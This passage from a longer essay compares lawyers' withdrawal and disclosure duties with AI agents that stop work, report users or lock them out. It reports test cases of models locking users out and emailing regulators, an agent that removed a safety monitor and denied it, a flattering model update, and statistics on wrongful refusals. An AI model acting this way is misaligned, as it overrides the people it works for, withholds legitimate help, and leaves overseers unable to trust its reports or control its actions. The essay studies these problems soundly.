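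Luban would keep the warning and would expect a longer argument than the rules call for. But warnings are hard to separate from threats once disclosure is possible. "If you send the bank those contracts, I'll have to tell it they're forged" is a fair warning if the lawyer would disclose the forgery anyway and wants only to stop the fraud. It becomes a threat if she says it to get a bigger fee. The model rules are not entirely consistent here. They let a lawyer reveal what she needs to prove a claim for her fee, but from 1983 to 2003 they didn't let her reveal a secret to save a lender from fraud.

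Singer Hutner badly applied a good principle, that a lawyer who leaves should do the client as little harm as possible. The firm spread its departure over several months to protect OPM, and the slow, polite handover also helped hide the fraud. A client is entitled to his papers and to time to find another lawyer, but not to a departure that conceals a continuing crime. Luban would go further and have lawyers consider harm to other people when deciding how and when to leave, so a lawyer might leave at a bad time for the client.

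Luban's acceptance of civil disobedience also weakens court review. If a judge ordered a lawyer to stay and help with a grave wrong, the lawyer might have to refuse and accept the punishment. Business deals like OPM's loans usually have no judge to ask. The SEC's proposal would have brought in an outside authority, but that authority would have learned of the lawyer's decision only after she had left.

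### What contextual justice would do instead of leaving

Simon thinks leaving is often a poor remedy, because it passes the problem to a lawyer who knows less about it. A lawyer who follows him would usually stay and change how she handles the matter. In the custody case, she could propose an independent evaluation of both parents and refuse to exaggerate the mother's illness. If the father rejected every approach that the law's purposes support, she could do nothing more that was useful for him, and leaving would make sense.

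In June 1980, a lawyer following Simon would have asked who was checking OPM's leases. The lenders were relying partly on Singer Hutner's own work, so the procedure for checking them had already failed. She would have refused to close another loan until the companies named in the leases had confirmed them. Once she knew about the forgeries, she would have pressed Goodman to tell the lenders, and told them herself if he refused, since Simon treats confidentiality as only a presumption. Disclosing the fraud without his consent would probably have violated the profession's code in 1980.

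Staying to put things right is also risky. Singer Hutner, too, thought it could keep Goodman honest, and it was getting more than half of its income from him at the time. Simon's lawyer would face the same financial temptation when judging Goodman's promises. A rule requiring the firm to leave in June unless Goodman explained what he had done would have given it less discretion to trust him.

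## AI agents that stop work, report users or lock them out

Suppose the manager of a care home asks an AI agent to move the home's records to new software overnight and send the monthly report to the inspectorate at eight in the morning. At two o'clock, while the manager is asleep, the agent finds that night staff logged hourly checks on a frail resident, but the door records show nobody entering her corridor between midnight and five on nine nights. The staff may have invented the checks, but the door reader may also be faulty, or the staff may prop the door open.

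A lawyer who found something similar in a client's papers could usually wait a day and ask, but the agent has a deadline and is halfway through a job. It could respond in seven ways, ordered roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | In the care home | Nearest counterpart for a lawyer | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a concern | Finish the job and tell the manager about the mismatch | Moral counselling | He may read it after the report has gone |
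| Decline a part | Send the report without the night checks, and say they are missing | Refusing a tactic but keeping the case | Another program may fill the gap without knowing why it is there |
| Stop and say so | Halt and leave a note | Withdrawal | The work is half done, with no successor and no court to ask |
| Stop silently | Halt, or pretend the software crashed | Abandoning a client | The manager may blame a fault and run the job again |
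| Warn others | Email the resident's daughter | Noisy withdrawal | The agent has usually vouched for nothing, so it has nothing to disown |
| Report outside | Write to the inspectorate | Disclosing a client's secret under an exception | No professional body can discipline the agent for a false report |
| Act against the user | Lock the manager out so that he can't alter the records | Daniel Bibb, the prosecutor who "threw" his own case | Bibb answered for it in person, and his superiors kept control of their office |

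The order is only rough, because a silent stop can do more harm than an open refusal. If the agent pretends the software crashed, the manager won't learn about the resident, and he may not realise he has to send the report himself.

The biggest difference between an agent stopping work and a lawyer withdrawing is the half-finished work the agent may leave. By two in the morning, the agent may have moved the medication schedules for one floor and not the other. If it simply halts, the nurses who come on at six will find half their patients in each system. A lawyer usually has a successor to take over, or a judge who can make her stay. An agent working at that hour has neither, so the people who set it to work have to decide beforehand how it may stop.

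The comparison with noisy withdrawal is also weaker than it looks, because a lawyer who disowns an opinion retracts her own statement, while an agent that emails the resident's daughter discloses the home's confidential information. The agent has no statement of its own to retract, since the monthly report goes out in the home's name.

OpenAI's guidance covers the lower steps fairly well. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told a model that can't fulfil an instruction to say so explicitly, and then to follow the remaining instructions or refuse if it has no way to proceed. OpenAI also ruled out the fifth step in a much milder case, where a user is having trouble with a colleague. The model can suggest how to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own.

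### Agents that disclose wrongdoing unasked

In tests, AI models have reported users and locked them out. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, was published in May 2025 and described what the model did when it discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. If it had access to a command line and an instruction such as "act boldly", it frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. In one scenario it worked for a drug company, found falsified safety data from a clinical trial and wrote to the American drug regulator. Anthropic gave no rate beyond "frequently", and warned that the behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

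Agrawal and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), using a set of staged misconduct scenarios called WhistleBench. They found that whistleblowing rates varied widely between model families. A system prompt that nudged the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially, while a more complex task lowered it, as did giving the agent more tools and a detailed workflow.

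The developer who sets up an agent has considerable influence over whether it reports anyone. An agent with only an email account and an instruction to serve the public has few ways to act on a concern besides reporting it. A form for queries and a rule about who reads them give it a more sensible option. Agents also report less when their tasks are complex, but this is less reassuring, because they may be noticing less.

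These findings rest on a broad definition, which *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes while arguing for a stricter one. An attempt counts if the agent, without the user's approval, writes to a government official, a media contact or an internal authority, or saves incriminating correspondence somewhere it shouldn't. In the care home, a message to the company's compliance officer would count the same as a message to a newspaper. The compliance officer might have the door reader checked, whereas a newspaper report could ruin the home even if the reader was simply faulty. A developer deciding how to train an agent would need separate rates for the two kinds of message.

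More recent models still go against orders in some tests. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation by Anthropic's researchers in which Claude overruled a fictional chief executive and helped an employee blow the whistle about a safety concern. The researchers constructed such scenarios deliberately, so it is hard to infer how Claude would behave in ordinary work. The lead researcher said the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

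That case is easier to defend than the drug company one, because the model helped a person who had already decided to report. Slavkovik and colleagues think agents have a duty not to obstruct people who want to blow the whistle. But helping the employee still meant taking sides between two people in the same organisation, and an agent can't always tell which of them is telling the truth.

Another weakness of tests like these is that a model may suspect the scenario is staged. An agent that thinks the inspectorate's address is fake has less reason to hesitate before writing to it. In the October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects matter at least as much. An email to a regulator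 could be a direct effect or a side effect, depending on what the agent thinks its task is.

### The lockout of November 2026

In November 2026 a group of AI agents locked a startup's cofounder, known as Davidad, out of the company's AI system for more than 24 hours. The other cofounder, writing as simeon_c (2026), discussed the cause a few days later in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad …” Incident*. The title alludes to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut back into his ship.

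The essay attributes this behavior to the safeguards that developers build into models to prevent misuse, particularly in cybersecurity. Developers train a model to resist long and sophisticated attempts to get forbidden help from it. In this account, the training makes the model "paranoid" about anything remotely connected with the forbidden subject, so it treats its own user as a threat. simeon_c also believes, but only weakly, that filters outside the model may add to the problem, because an agent's run ends when a filter triggers.

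One incident can't establish the theory, but simeon_c proposes experiments that could test it. Researchers could write prompts ranging from closely related to cybersecurity to obviously unrelated, and measure how often models act against the user. If the theory is right, the rate should rise steeply as the prompts get close to cybersecurity. Researchers could also compare models with and without built-in safeguards, testing each with filters ranging from none to very strict. If agents lock users out just as often during unrelated work, such as reconciling a bakery's invoices, the safeguards are probably not the cause.

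The policy proposal has less evidence behind it. simeon_c's best guess is to remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that end an agent's run. For biological risks, simeon_c would keep the filters but remove the safeguards trained into the model. OpenAI and Anthropic would each estimate the share of recent critical cyber incidents that involved its models, then double it to approximate the share for all closed models. If the result exceeded half, simeon_c thinks removing the built-in cyber safeguards would be an obvious choice.

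That test is inadequate because it leaves out the attacks the safeguards stopped, which are the ones that removing the safeguards would let through. The share of successful attacks that used closed models shows only how often attackers got past the safeguards.

A company can reduce the risk before the experiments are done by giving agents no control over who can log in, so that they can't lock anyone out. In 2025 OpenAI recommended giving agents only the access a job requires, and treated expanding an agent's permissions as a side effect to minimize. It also required an agent that delegates work to make sure its sub-agents respect the same limits and obey requests to stop. This requirement is particularly important when agents work in a group, because one agent's mistaken suspicion can spread to the others through shared notes.

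### The case against destructive refusal

The lockout prompted a more general argument in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. A refusal is destructive if the AI system harms the user as well as declining the work. Examples include locking the user out and writing memory files to prevent other copies of the AI from completing the task. In a third example, a safety system reacts to hacking-related text by switching the user to a weaker model, without any decision by the model itself.

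The third example shows how an attacker can exploit a refusal. Someone who wants to break into a company can plant text about hacking where the company's AI agent will read it. The safeguard then replaces the agent with a model that is easier to fool, which makes the attack more likely to succeed.

The same weakness is worse if the agent acts against people it suspects. Suppose the care home dismissed a night worker last month but forgot to cancel his login. He deletes some door records, and the agent concludes that the manager is covering up neglect. If it locks the manager out, the home loses access to its medication schedules, even though the dismissed worker never touched them. A planted file or a forged email can also make an innocent user look guilty, and the agent can't interview anyone to check.

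An attacker can also interrupt the work of an agent that only stops, but the manager can check the corridor, read the agent's note and restart the job in the morning. He may have no way to reverse a lockout, because developers train models to resist even very persuasive pushback. As hadad points out, an honest user with a good explanation and an attacker with a false one may write much the same thing. Luban advises lawyers to stop doubting once they have decided, which would be dangerous advice for an agent that can lock users out.

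In the essay's main example, a cybersecurity safeguard mistakes routine maintenance on a hospital's medical records for an attack. The agent locks the records, and doctors in the middle of critical procedures can't read them. The example is invented, but a real case would require only one mistaken judgment and an agent with enough access.

Another of hadad's arguments is that lockouts would mostly affect people doing ordinary work, because a serious criminal can run an agent inside an isolated virtual machine, where it can't lock anything important. This is convincing about professional criminals, but a manager who falsifies records is unlikely to set up a virtual machine first. According to hadad, businesses that suffer an outage will also switch to a less careful developer. That is a prediction, and a customer might instead stay and demand tighter permissions.

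The remaining argument, from hadad, is that if developers teach a model that it may sabotage its user when it thinks this is justified, the lesson probably won't stay within the cases they had in mind. Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because ethical training on one kind of harm carried over to others in their small model. But they didn't train the model to sabotage anyone.

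Despite the title, hadad allows that there may be "certain very extreme cases" in which an AI should work against someone. If a user were about to poison a reservoir and needed nothing more from the agent, for example, refusing to help would prevent nothing. According to the essay, the provider can close the account or, in severe circumstances, notify the authorities, but the agent shouldn't make that decision. This means a person reviews the suspicion before anyone acts on it, but the review takes time and happens only if the provider looks.

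### A ban on enforcement, or authorised channels

In 2025, OpenAI similarly kept for itself a power to report users that it denied to its models. It said that its models must not take up the enforcement of laws or morality as a goal, and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. It also disclosed that it monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

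That version of the ban predates the October 2026 revision, so its wording may not be current, but the revision also supports such a ban. Mowshowitz found that the red lines were unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. OpenAI also added a rule against getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that is barred from writing to the inspectorate can't have another agent do it. Under the new principle on human oversight, the model should flag its disagreements and otherwise defer, which is hard to reconcile with reporting a user on its own initiative.

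Anthropic has moved away from the behaviour of Claude Opus 4. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that Claude's constitution tells the model to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also asked Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for the time being, because it did not think the model's judgement was good enough yet.

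Slavkovik and colleagues disagree with a complete ban. They argue that in some contexts agents have a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing, but they reject "random snitching" by email or social media. In their proposal, a disclosure counts as whistleblowing only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It breaks a duty of secrecy.
2. It accuses the "producer", the organisation that made or deployed the agent, of non-trivial wrongdoing.
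3. The agent had privileged access to the information.
4. The claim is coherent, and no highly reliable evidence contradicts it.
5. The agent uses an authorised channel and begins with internal compliance. In an urgent case it may go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator.

An institution, which could be a person or another program, then gives the agent a pseudonym, restricts who can see the information and opens an investigation. If internal compliance does not act in time, the case can move up to the auditor and the regulator. If an agent breaks secrecy through a reporting channel without meeting the conditions, the institution treats this as an unauthorised disclosure and may impose a sanction.

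Their most practical example is the software that asks website visitors whether they accept tracking. Studies have found that some sites collect data even when visitors refuse. A reporting function in the software could notify the producer that the site had ignored a refusal, then an auditor if nothing changed, and finally users and regulators. This is a good case for automatic reporting because the software can compare the visitor's choice with what the site did next, without having to infer anyone's motives.

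The care home case is harder because the dismissed worker's tampering could pass the test in the fourth condition. The altered door record is coherent, and nothing reliable contradicts it. The proposal would still work better than an agent acting alone, because the first report goes to someone inside the home who can go and test the door. But the agent may skip that person if it judges the matter urgent, so an attacker would try to fake urgency.

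The proposal also deals mainly with organisations. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about a user as a separate problem, closer to the exceptions to medical confidentiality, and favour very strong privacy at home. They discuss a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that detects a teenager's marijuana smoke. They conclude that the agent's duty is unclear even in the case of the plot. At work, the user and the producer are harder to tell apart. The manager uses the agent, but the company that runs the home deployed it, so a report about falsified checks might concern either of them.

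OpenAI's ban and this proposal conflict less than they seem to, because the ban covers goals that a model adopts for itself. If the company that runs the home tells the agent to send every mismatch in the care records to its compliance officer, the agent is following an instruction when it reports one. Companies could therefore build the lowest rung of the ladder now. This would also give the agent the kind of obvious alternative that lowered whistleblowing in WhistleBench.

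The more drastic steps remain in dispute. Companies are unlikely to instruct an agent to report them to a regulator, and Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that producers have reasons to resist, including the cost and the risk that attackers will use the reporting function to extract secrets. They want governments to decide what machines may report. They also want legal protection for the engineers who build such systems, because it isn't clear that the European Union's whistleblower protection covers someone who delegates the reporting to a machine.

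Until those arrangements exist, the ban seems the better rule, but it can also lead to harm. Suppose an insurer's agent had read Hannah's letter about David Spaulding's aneurysm. Under the ban, it could have urged the insurer to warn him and refused to draft the settlement. If the insurer had ignored it, the agent would have had to leave him in danger. OpenAI's exception might not have helped, since it provides for referrals to the police, and an undisclosed medical report isn't an obvious police matter.

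### What an orderly stop would contain

Much of the planning for an orderly stop has to happen before the work begins. OpenAI's 2025 text required the user and the agent to share a clear understanding of what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Every such agreement had to include a time after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new agreement. The care home's manager could have agreed that the agent would back up the old records, move one floor at a time and ring the deputy manager about anything that might endanger a resident.

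When the agent finds the mismatch at two o'clock, it would then take these steps:

1. **Hold the disputed action.** It doesn't send the report. The rest of the job may be able to continue, much as in an example from the October 2026 Model Spec that KIberblick describes, where an agent that pays bills automatically asks first if the bank details have changed.
2. **Bring the other work to a safe point.** It finishes moving the medication schedules or restores the old ones, so that the nurses have one complete set at six.
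3. **Stop its helpers.** Any sub-agent that could still send the report has to receive the same instruction.
4. **Tell the people it agreed to tell.** It rings the deputy manager, because the resident may be going unchecked tonight, and leaves a note for the manager.
5. **Leave control where it was.** It changes no passwords, hides no files and leaves no memory note telling other agents to refuse.

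The note might read: "I haven't sent the inspection report. The log lists hourly checks in the east corridor on nine nights when the door records show nobody going in. The door reader may be faulty. All medication schedules are in the new system, and the old copies are intact. The report is due at eight, and everything except the night checks is ready."

This gives the manager the facts without accusing him, and enough time to send the report himself or ask the inspectorate for an extension. It also sets no conditions. An agent that refused to resume work unless he confessed to the inspectorate would be threatening him, as a lawyer would be if she used a client's secret to pressure the client.

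The manager also needs a record that the agent can't edit, because an agent's account of its own conduct may be false. Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A separate log would let the manager confirm that the old schedules are intact before he relies on them.

If the manager invented the checks himself, he can delete the note and send the report by hand. The deputy manager will still know about the corridor, because the manager agreed to that phone call before the agent started. Without a second contact, the agent would have told only the manager, who had the most to hide.

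## One model judging for millions of users

The care home's agent had to interpret one set of door records, but the company that trained it shaped how every copy of the model will treat suspicious records, in every home, office and bank that uses it. This raises two separate objections. The scale argument is that even a small error rate wrongs a great many people when a model handles millions of requests. The homogeneity argument is that a client whom one lawyer turns away can try another, because lawyers' judgments vary, but a person wrongly refused by one copy of a model will tend to be refused by the others.

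### The scale argument

Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them from people planning a serious wrong. It flags 95% of the wrongdoers and 1% of the innocent users, and it intervenes whenever it flags someone. It therefore intervenes against 95 wrongdoers and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent users. Fewer than one intervention in a hundred is right, even though the model classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

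This happens because wrongdoers are so rare. Catching all 100 would add only five right interventions. If the model flagged 0.1% of innocent users, it would still intervene wrongly about 1,000 times. Right and wrong interventions would be roughly equal in number only if it flagged about one innocent user in 10,000.

The 1% error rate is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models wrongly refused three harmless tasks when the prompt included a persona. The average was 1.4% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% for rating politeness and 14.7% for rating offensiveness. On the last task, individual models ranged from 0% to 87%. These are test results, not estimates for ordinary use. Still, even a 1% error rate would produce a million mistakes for every 100 million innocent requests, and OpenAI described systems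 with hundreds of millions of users in 2025.

How much this matters depends on what the model does when it flags someone. With 9,999 wrong interventions for 95 right ones, stopping a wrongdoer has to do about 105 times as much good as a mistaken intervention does harm for the policy to break even. A one-line ethical comment could easily meet that standard. A refusal might meet it if the wrong is grave and the refusal prevents it. Locking a manager out of medication schedules almost certainly wouldn't. The scale argument is therefore strongest against disclosure and barely weakens the case for the early steps of moral activism, arguing and objecting. It also applies to contextual justice whenever an assistant has to guess that a procedure has broken down, because some guesses will be wrong.

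None of this depends on there being only one model. Thousands of different lawyers with the same error rates would also wrong 9,999 of a million clients. Lawyers may well make fewer mistakes, but that would be because they can meet the client and read the file, not because there are many of them.

### The homogeneity argument

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a client takes a certain kind of lawful request to ten lawyers, each of whom independently refuses with probability 0.2. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. If he instead tries ten assistants that run on one model, which also refuses with probability 0.2 but whose copies all give the same answer, the chance that all ten refuse is one in five.

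The model refuses no more often than each lawyer does. But different lawyers refuse different clients, so nearly every client finds help, while the model always refuses the same people. Wherever those people live, they are in the same position as the couple in Kruse's small town.

The contrast is overstated on both sides. Lawyers share prejudices, so their refusals aren't independent. Suppose nearly everybody dislikes one client in ten, and each lawyer refuses such clients with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.12. Each lawyer still refuses about a fifth of all clients, but all ten lawyers refuse about one client in 29. Copies of a model don't always give the same answer, and a user who rephrases a request may get a different one. Even so, ten lawyers who all refuse one client in 29 leave far fewer people without help than a single judge who refuses one in five.

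### Where the idea came from

Writers on computer security warned about "monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same system, before the worry spread to algorithms that screen people for jobs and loans. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagined two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, whereas ranking the candidates itself would have given it an independent assessment.

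Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two firms does better by adopting it whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had used their own judgment. They mentioned a different harm, that some applicants might be rejected by every firm, but they didn't model it.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied that second harm in *Picking on the Same Person*. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. They measure how concentrated failures are by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent decisions would produce, calculated as it was for the ten lawyers. A result of 1 means the failures are no more concentrated than they would be by chance. For the shared model above, the result is 0.2 ÷ 0.2¹⁰, or nearly two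 million.

Their experiments gave far less dramatic results. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often. But when developers adapted one general model to several tasks, sharing the model didn't always increase these repeated failures, and the effect depended on how they adapted it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total welfare that one kind of hiring market can lose, and describes the risk as apparently not grave. But hiring is also an imperfect comparison, because a firm that rejects one applicant usually hires another, whereas nobody else gets the letter that an assistant wrongly refuses to write.

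### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If users can switch to a rival model, the homogeneity argument depends on how similar the rivals are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

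Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The researchers acknowledge that some of these applicants may simply have been unsuited to the job.

In a later paper, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) cast doubt on such measurements, pointing out that models may fail together merely because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own errors, so they couldn't tell a hard question from a blind spot that all the models shared. The distinction matters a lot to a developer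 who wants more varied models, but less to a user whom every model has refused.

Language models also made strongly correlated errors in forecasting tests. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of ten did slightly worse than a single copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

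The evidence on open-ended writing is more contested. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers compared time to a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between different models' answers was 71% to 82%. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied that answers to the same request look similar on this measure even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.8. But pairs from the first study passed it two to three times as often, and in a sample from 15 newer models, four in five answers still compared time to a river. Some convergence seems real. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, but Kim and colleagues cite a study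 by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

### Whether different models judge alike

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes about chemistry and still differ about what to refuse. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from four companies on some 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Responses diverged substantially across most of the models in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025)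 also found that companies' models weigh moral considerations differently, though from a small sample of questions.

Models agree more on simpler questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and to models. Three leading models agreed with each other 91% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The gap was much wider in the reasons they gave. On everyday moral cases, the overlap in the principles chosen was 0.69 among the models and 0.42 among the people, where 1 would mean identical choices.

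Using 1,618 real dilemmas, Russo (2025) found in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that models reproduced the spread of human opinion only where people largely agreed, and that models drew on a narrower set of values than people did. So models seem to fall furthest short of the variety of human opinion in the disputed cases where a refused client would most want a second opinion.

The homogeneity argument depends on how often every available model refuses the same harmless request. These studies don't measure that directly, and it can't be calculated from each model's refusal rate alone. In Jordan's tests, two models refused 45.2% and 15.2% of the same set of harmless prompts. If their refusals were independent, they would overlap on about 7% of the prompts. If the stricter model refused everything the other did, they would overlap on 15%. Pattison and colleagues give one example of useful variety.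 They sent two models the same request from an imaginary journalist under authoritarian censorship, and one gave practical advice while the other refused.

### OpenAI on adjudicating morality

The worry about "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which OpenAI published in March 2026, is mainly about homogeneity. Wendel's objection from moral disagreement was about a lawyer imposing one contested view on one client, but a company that trained its models on its own view of the social good would impose that view on everyone who uses them.

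Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) starts from a similar concern. Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and Anthropic wants to avoid "a homogenization of views". Anthropic still lets Claude state opinions and decline tasks if it does so openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Openness matters because a user who knows the model isn't really helping can try another one.

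OpenAI's statement is a good argument for keeping the company's moral decisions few and visible, but the company can't avoid making them. It acknowledges in the same document that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgments that greater intelligence can't settle. It makes many such judgments when it chooses which rules users may change and how its models behave when nobody has given an instruction.

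### Variety from rivals and settings

Users can restore some variety by switching models. Suppose ten models have the error rates from the scale example and make mistakes independently, and that everyone refused by one model tries the next. The last row shows a model that never refuses, for comparison.

| | Wrongdoers who get no help, of 100 | Innocent users who get no help, of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
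| One model for everyone | 95 | 9,999 |
| Ten independent models, tried in turn | 60 | Almost certainly none |
| One model that never refuses | 0 | 0 |

Real models aren't independent, so the figures for ten rivals would lie between those in the first two rows. Variety would let most of the innocent users get help by shopping around, but some wrongdoers would get help the same way.

Switching to another company's model probably does a user more good than arguing with the same one. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models in nine scenes in which a user pushes back. Newer models held their position more often than older ones. How they held it, such as by warning the user or offering an alternative, depended on which company made them.

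Settings can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, although they studied creative writing, not refusals. OpenAI lets users change many of its models' defaults, but not its hard rules. A landlord whose property-management company chose the model may not be able to switch to another, and an agent working overnight won't look for a second opinion.

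The reply that users can choose among rival models helps moral activism most. Luban answered the charge that moral activists override their clients by saying that clients could find help elsewhere, and a model with strong moral views is much less worrying if it has rivals with different ones. But its refusals then prevent less harm. The reply does little for contextual justice. If the law's purposes don't support the landlord's waiver, a rival model that writes the letter anyway has misjudged the merits, and a choice of models lets the landlord use the one that got it wrong.

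### Publishing, testing and correcting one policy

A company can publish the rules for its model, and researchers can check whether the model follows them. A lawyer's private refusals usually leave no record, and nobody can test her on 300,000 cases. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules lets people tell faults from intended behaviour and forces the company to make any change explicit. Anthropic adds that it can see patterns across many conversations that would not be visible in any single one. A lawyer who wrongly turned away a nurse asking about overdoses might never learn that other lawyers were doing the same.

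Zhang and colleagues show how such testing might work. They looked for requests on which five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, and had three models, including one of the five, check the responses against the Model Spec. All five failed the check in 9.7% of these cases, compared with 0.7% of cases where they mostly agreed. Many of the failures pointed to contradictions or vague wording in the rules themselves, which OpenAI could fix for everyone. But any two of the checking models agreed only about 70% of the time on whether a response complied.

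Central correction also has a weakness, because a bad update reaches everyone as quickly as a good one. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but flattery is easy to notice. An omission is harder to notice, because a tenant who never learns that she had a right to stay will not complain that the landlord's assistant did not mention it.

This reply helps contextual justice most. Simon wanted courts and professional bodies to develop standards case by case and hold lawyers to them, but he never explained in detail how they would find enough cases. Tests on a model can supply thousands, though they don't supply an outside body to decide who was right. The reply helps moral activism less, because Luban distrusted formulas and left the final judgment to the lawyer's conscience. A company can still test whether its model objects to cruelty, but it must first write down which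 cruelties count.

### Treating like cases alike

Not all variety in human judgment is valuable. Some lawyers refuse a client after thinking about the case, but others refuse because they dislike people of the client's race. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on hiring in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant could avoid the worst firms by applying elsewhere, but she shouldn't have to. If one model advises everyone, two landlords with the same facts should get the same answer, and neither gains an advantage by knowing which lawyer to call.

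That is a legal value as much as a moral one, so it suits contextual justice. But Simon also wanted lawyers to notice when cases differ. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about amounts to 500 people and 26 models. The people were asked what was legally reasonable or ideal, and the models only what was reasonable. The models' answers broadly tracked the people's but were far more uniform. Nearly all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat for repairs.

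Patel and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule, which was Simon's complaint about the legal profession. But the questions gave almost no circumstances, so we can't tell whether the models would have adjusted to a burst pipe or a tenant who works nights. Some American statutes specify 24 hours, so the models may just have recalled that figure.

A uniform standard can also favour the same side in every case. If it favours landlords, a tenant gains little from being treated like every other tenant. The models' median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal was 90 days, compared with 10 among the people. For how long an employer may stop a former worker from joining a competitor, the median was 12 months for the models and 6 for the people. Overall, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male,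 older and more educated participants.

### Never judging is also one policy

A company such as OpenAI would still be making a very broad moral decision if it trained its model never to judge a lawful request. It would be deciding that the people affected by lawful requests must look after themselves. In the table, that model wrongs no innocent user, but it helps all 100 wrongdoers in every million requests, and it does so in every country and trade at once.

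The homogeneity argument also applies to this policy. Among ten defence firms in Minnesota, perhaps one would have told John Zimmerman about the aneurysm and urged him to warn David Spaulding. If every insurer used the same partisan model, none of their policyholders would get that advice. Third parties also have less choice than users. A landlord who dislikes one assistant can try another, but his tenant has no say in which one the landlord uses.

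This reply supports both moral activism and contextual justice by removing the presumption that silence is the neutral choice. It doesn't show that either model would do better, but it makes the choice depend on how many people each policy would harm, how badly, and which of them could get help elsewhere. In the landlord's letter, a sentence telling the tenant about her right does the landlord very little harm if the assistant has misjudged him. Across a million such letters, the harm to each landlord would still be very small, and some tenants would keep their homes.
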